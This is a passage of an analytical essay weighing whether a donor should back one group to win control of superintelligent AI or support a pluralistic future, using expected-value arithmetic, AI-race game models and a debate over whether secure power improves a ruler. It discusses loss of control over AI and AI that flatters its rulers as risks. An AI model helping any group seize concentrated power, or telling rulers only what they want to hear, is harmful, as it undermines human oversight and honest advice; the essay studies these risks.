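A value of −1 means a future as bad as the favoured group's would be good. The threshold depends most on how the favoured group's future compares with the pluralistic one, and a supporter of the bet has to argue that the favoured group's would be much better. If all three futures were worth a tenth as much, the threshold would still be 51 per cent.

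### Whether one group is likelier to reach a very good future

The most ambitious defence of that gap starts from the idea that very good futures are rare. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching one to sailing for a small and distant island. A society could be rich and peaceful and still fall far short, for example by mistreating digital minds it designed never to complain. MacAskill now thinks the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

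A supporter of the bet could use that estimate. If a pluralistic future is worth 0.1, a win by the favoured group 1 and a win by anyone else 0.02, the bet has the higher expected value when the group's chance of winning is above about 8 per cent.

However, the favoured group would also find it hard to reach a small island. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians, meaning they want as much happiness as possible in the world. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If they disagree, each will think the other's ideal future wastes most of its potential. A group of honest and public-spirited engineers could go wrong in the same way, and then its future would be worth far less than 1. So the rarity of very good futures helps the bet only if one group is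 more likely to reach them than many groups together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that concentrated power makes a good outcome less likely, because a small group may not include anyone with the right values. Suppose that one person in a thousand would hold those values after careful thought and act on them. A ruler picked at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of them, and a random council of a hundred would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Ten thousand people with power would almost certainly include at least one. Supporters of a particular group can fairly object that they are not picking at random, but their favourite would have to be far more likely than a random person to have the right values to match the odds of a larger group.

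A few people with the right values could achieve a lot by trading with everyone else. In one of the essay's examples, most people want a comfortable, fairly conventional utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Trade would achieve less if both sides wanted every galaxy for incompatible purposes, because they would have little to exchange. A majority might also ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them to extort concessions from someone who does. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in a pluralistic future. A single ruler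 would have nobody to exchange threats with, which counts in the bet's favour. The figure of 0.5 therefore assumes institutions that protect minorities and prevent extortion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against seeking power for oneself partly by calculating how little it would achieve. In a world where nobody's values ever converge, a person with a billionth of the world's power might multiply that power a hundredfold over a lifetime and still raise the value of the future by only about one part in a million. A leading AI company starts with far more than a billionth of the world's power, so these figures don't apply to it, and this part of the case is weaker against betting on one.

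### If a contest is coming anyway

Supporters can also argue that the pluralistic future is not an available option, because other companies and states will compete for control whatever the donor does. On this view, the donor can only choose whom to help.

If that is true, the argument about bad winners supports the bet, because the worse the other winners would be, the more the donor gains by making one of them less likely to win. With the original figures, raising the group's chance from 20 to 25 per cent raises the value of the contest from 0.25 to 0.29. The help is worthwhile unless it also adds more than about 12 percentage points to the risk of losing everything.

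If there is a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the contest and reaching the pluralistic future, raising the group's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of avoidance by 2.3 points. A donor should fund avoidance if the money would raise its chance by more than 2.3 points for each point it could add to the group's chance of winning, but should back the best contender if avoidance seems hopeless and the backing adds little danger. So the disagreement depends largely on what it would take to avoid a contest, which is the subject of several models.

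Katzke and Futerman argue that rivalry between states over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be above one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, a state should race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

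They give three reasons why winning alone would be worth so little. A rival with nuclear weapons might attack rather than let the project finish. The developers might lose control of the AI, which is more likely if it improves fast enough to give a decisive advantage. And the people who control the AI might end democracy at home.

That last reason is weaker than it looks, because the same outcome that endangers the country would benefit whoever expects to be in command. A ruthless leader could therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where the rest of the country sees a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman assume that states act to survive, and they don't consider what leaders want for themselves.

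Trust also requires a way to check that states are complying. Katzke and Futerman adopt Coe and Vaynman's view that arms control usually fails because inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance also reveal its military secrets. They think superintelligence is a favourable case for inspection, since a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a state could keep apart from its military computers. They admit that checking would be harder if developers learned to train such systems at many scattered sites or with much less computing power.

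Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when pausing would serve a state's own interests. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad the loss of control would be. They find four possible situations:

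- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it fears losing.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but otherwise both race.
- The leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake.

The last of these is a selection effect between states, since caution becomes a handicap that a less cautious rival can exploit.

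A simplified case shows how bad a catastrophe has to be for pausing together to be better than racing alone. Suppose that two equal states would each have an even chance of winning if both paused, that a state racing alone would certainly finish first, and that the loser gets nothing. If winning safely is worth 1, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state. Racing alone is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe, so pausing together is better only if that harm is above 2.3. If the loser kept 0.3, say because the winner had promised to share the benefits, harm above 1.3 would be enough. A pause is therefore easier to agree when losing is less bad. In both cases, a state that expects its rival to race should still race.

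Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the loss of control as catastrophic. They cite open letters by researchers and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is fairly weak evidence of what decision-makers think, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

Restraint between companies can be stable without government help if the danger is great enough. In the earlier illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes possible at a yearly disaster rate of 10 per cent. Above 25 per cent, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. If safety research moved at four-fifths of the firms' top speed instead of half, these thresholds would fall to 4 and 10 per cent. A donor could therefore make restraint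 easier by paying for safety research that every company can use, without backing any one company.

In this model, the threat of retaliation holds firms back. It would not deter a firm that expected to win outright before anyone could respond, so the result applies better to ordinary commercial competition than to the last stage of a contest for control.

These models give little support for a company slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the employees who signed the July letter accept that no laboratory can realistically do so, which is why they asked the government for help. The models also don't show that a contest is inevitable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If so, Americans could start the contest they fear by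 racing because they think China already is.

### Whether secure power would improve the winner

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the winner's character when they win matters less than people suppose. He makes this argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, which grew out of a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it.

Herd accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, but he thinks "secure power probably purifies". Rulers have always had to fear overthrow, rely on flatterers for information and live off their subjects' labour. Someone with sole command of an obedient superintelligence would have none of these problems. They would gain nothing from cruelty and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. Herd expects honest advice from the AI and criticism from other people to make most such rulers better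 over decades or centuries. Davidson has suggested something similar about rulers who no longer gain by treating people badly.

Much of Herd's evidence concerns the great harm dictators have done through ignorance and greed. A Soviet regional official, for example, promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd also argues that Russian nobles exploited their serfs mainly for money and seldom out of sadism. He admits that everything he knows about serfdom came from asking two AI models, so the serfdom example is best taken as an illustration.

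He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent, if one of the people most likely to gain control does so alone. He says these figures are guesses.

Suppose Herd is right and his good outcomes are worth 0.8. If a horrible outcome has a 10 per cent chance and is worth −1, an average winner's future is worth 0.62. That would be better than the pluralistic future whoever won the contest, so the donor would have much less reason to prefer one group to another. But if a horrible outcome is worth −5, because a sadist could torture people for as long as they liked, an average winner's future is worth only 0.22. Whether Herd's estimate is reassuring therefore depends on how bad the worst tenth, or the worst hundredth, of outcomes could be.

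cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from history, which is that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrific to the Congolese, although he was the same man in both countries. Herd replies that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to take anything from anyone. To cousin_it, a ruler who doesn't need people may simply prefer to replace them with other creatures, or may impose an ideology on them with the best of intentions.

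They also disagree about advice. cousin_it expects rulers to choose an AI that tells them what they want to hear. Herd answers that a ruler would have to ask for flattery openly and would find it hard to forget having done so. But he concedes elsewhere that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to ask for flattery.

Some readers were harsher. One called the evidence "wishful thinking" and objected that a decent person won't hurt others even when there is something to gain, so tyrants who hurt people for profit or pleasure are no less evil for having those motives. Herd replied that he was describing a world without the profit motive, and that even among the powerful, most people have more empathy than sadism. Another reader asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything they asked for and faced no difficulty unless they requested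 it.

Billionaires' giving is some evidence of what very rich people do with money they don't need. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about 800 billion dollars a year without spending any of their capital, and that they give away about 50 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. This fits the view that most people place some value on strangers, but not much. If a ruler gave away 6 per cent of a vastly larger economy, everyone could still live extremely well.

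Herd and MacAskill also mean different things by a good future. Herd mostly means one that the people living in it would approve of. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how close a future comes to the best possible one, and on that scale a contented population under an unimaginative ruler might score 0.1. Herd's reply is therefore most persuasive to people who would be satisfied with safety and plenty for all. It is much less persuasive to those who back one group because they think very good futures are rare, since they already assume most other winners would not bring one about.

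Herd's argument also starts from a ruler who already has secure power, but someone has to win that power first, in a contest that he agrees makes people worse. He expects the winner to recover over time but allows that the early years could be rough. Some decisions made in those years, such as who owns the resources of other star systems or what rights digital minds have, might be irreversible by the time the ruler improved.

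### Whether spreading powerful AI widely would be worse

Herd also argues directly against the pluralistic future. If most people had an AI that could invent weapons and build still better AI, society would need a defence against every weapon they might create. If there were 20 kinds of weapon and a 95 per cent chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being safe from all 20 would be only 36 per cent. Whoever struck first might win, so the arrangement could favour the most vicious. Preventing this would take constant surveillance of everyone, and Herd points out that whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI out was meant to avoid.

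cousin_it thinks that defences would improve along with weapons. One person's AI could cure a virus that another's had designed, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and governments with much stronger AI could detect anything larger. Even if this is usually right, it has to be right about every weapon that could kill millions of people, which is a lot to assume.

Herd makes a strong argument against giving everybody an AI capable of taking over the world, but a pluralistic future does not require that. Power today is spread among governments, courts, companies and voters, although very few of them have nuclear weapons. Several institutions could likewise control the most dangerous AI together, while everyone else used versions that refuse to help make weapons. Herd says that a small group would probably be safer than one ruler, and much safer if it answered to a democratic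 process. He also raises the possibility of sharing control of the surveillance and using encryption to protect private information. Both he and cousin_it would rather nobody built such AI yet.

If the danger from small groups lowered the value of a pluralistic future from 0.5 to 0.3, the favoured group would need a 26 per cent chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. A group with a 20 per cent chance would still be a bad bet, but only slightly. The third reply therefore strengthens the case for betting on one group, but not enough to justify it unless pluralism would be so unstable that it usually ended in catastrophe or another contest.

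### Rules that bind whoever wins

A donor can also try to improve the outcome by supporting limits on what any winner can do. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends safeguards like those in the coups report, such as AI that refuses to help anyone seize power.

On the original figures, with a one-in-five chance for the favoured group, the contest has an expected value of 0.25. If rules raised the value of any other winner's future from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected value would rise to 0.40. To gain as much by backing the group, the donor would have to raise its chance of winning from 20 to 38 per cent. The rules would still be worth having if they hindered the favoured group and lowered the value of its future to 0.9, because the expected value would be 0.38. If the rules had only an even chance of holding, it would be 0.32.

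Rules also offer protection if the donor has misjudged the favoured group, if power changes it, or if somebody else takes command of what it has built. And by making defeat less terrible, they give everyone less reason to race, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

A winner with a decisive advantage could ignore these rules. They are likely to hold only if they are built into the AI and into how its owners share control of it before anyone has that advantage. But rules that do hold might bind the future to a mistake. MacAskill therefore recommends laws that expire unless people renew them, as Thomas Jefferson did when he argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started to negotiate permanent ones five years later and brought those into force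 four years after that. MacAskill notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

It is sometimes possible to support both a leader and rules. MacAskill thinks a large lead could give the leader time to slow down at the critical moment, but he prefers leads that do not put one body in charge of everything. His examples are a country whose power is spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, and a project that includes the whole world. A leader could also guarantee its rivals a share of the benefits. MacAskill argues that 80 per cent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

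A donor could therefore make any support conditional on the group accepting outside limits on its own power. A group that wants a good future for everyone would lose little by agreeing, provided that the limits could expire and did not hand the lead to a rival. A group that only pretends to want this might also agree, so the donor should ask for limits that somebody else can enforce, and ask while the group still needs the money.
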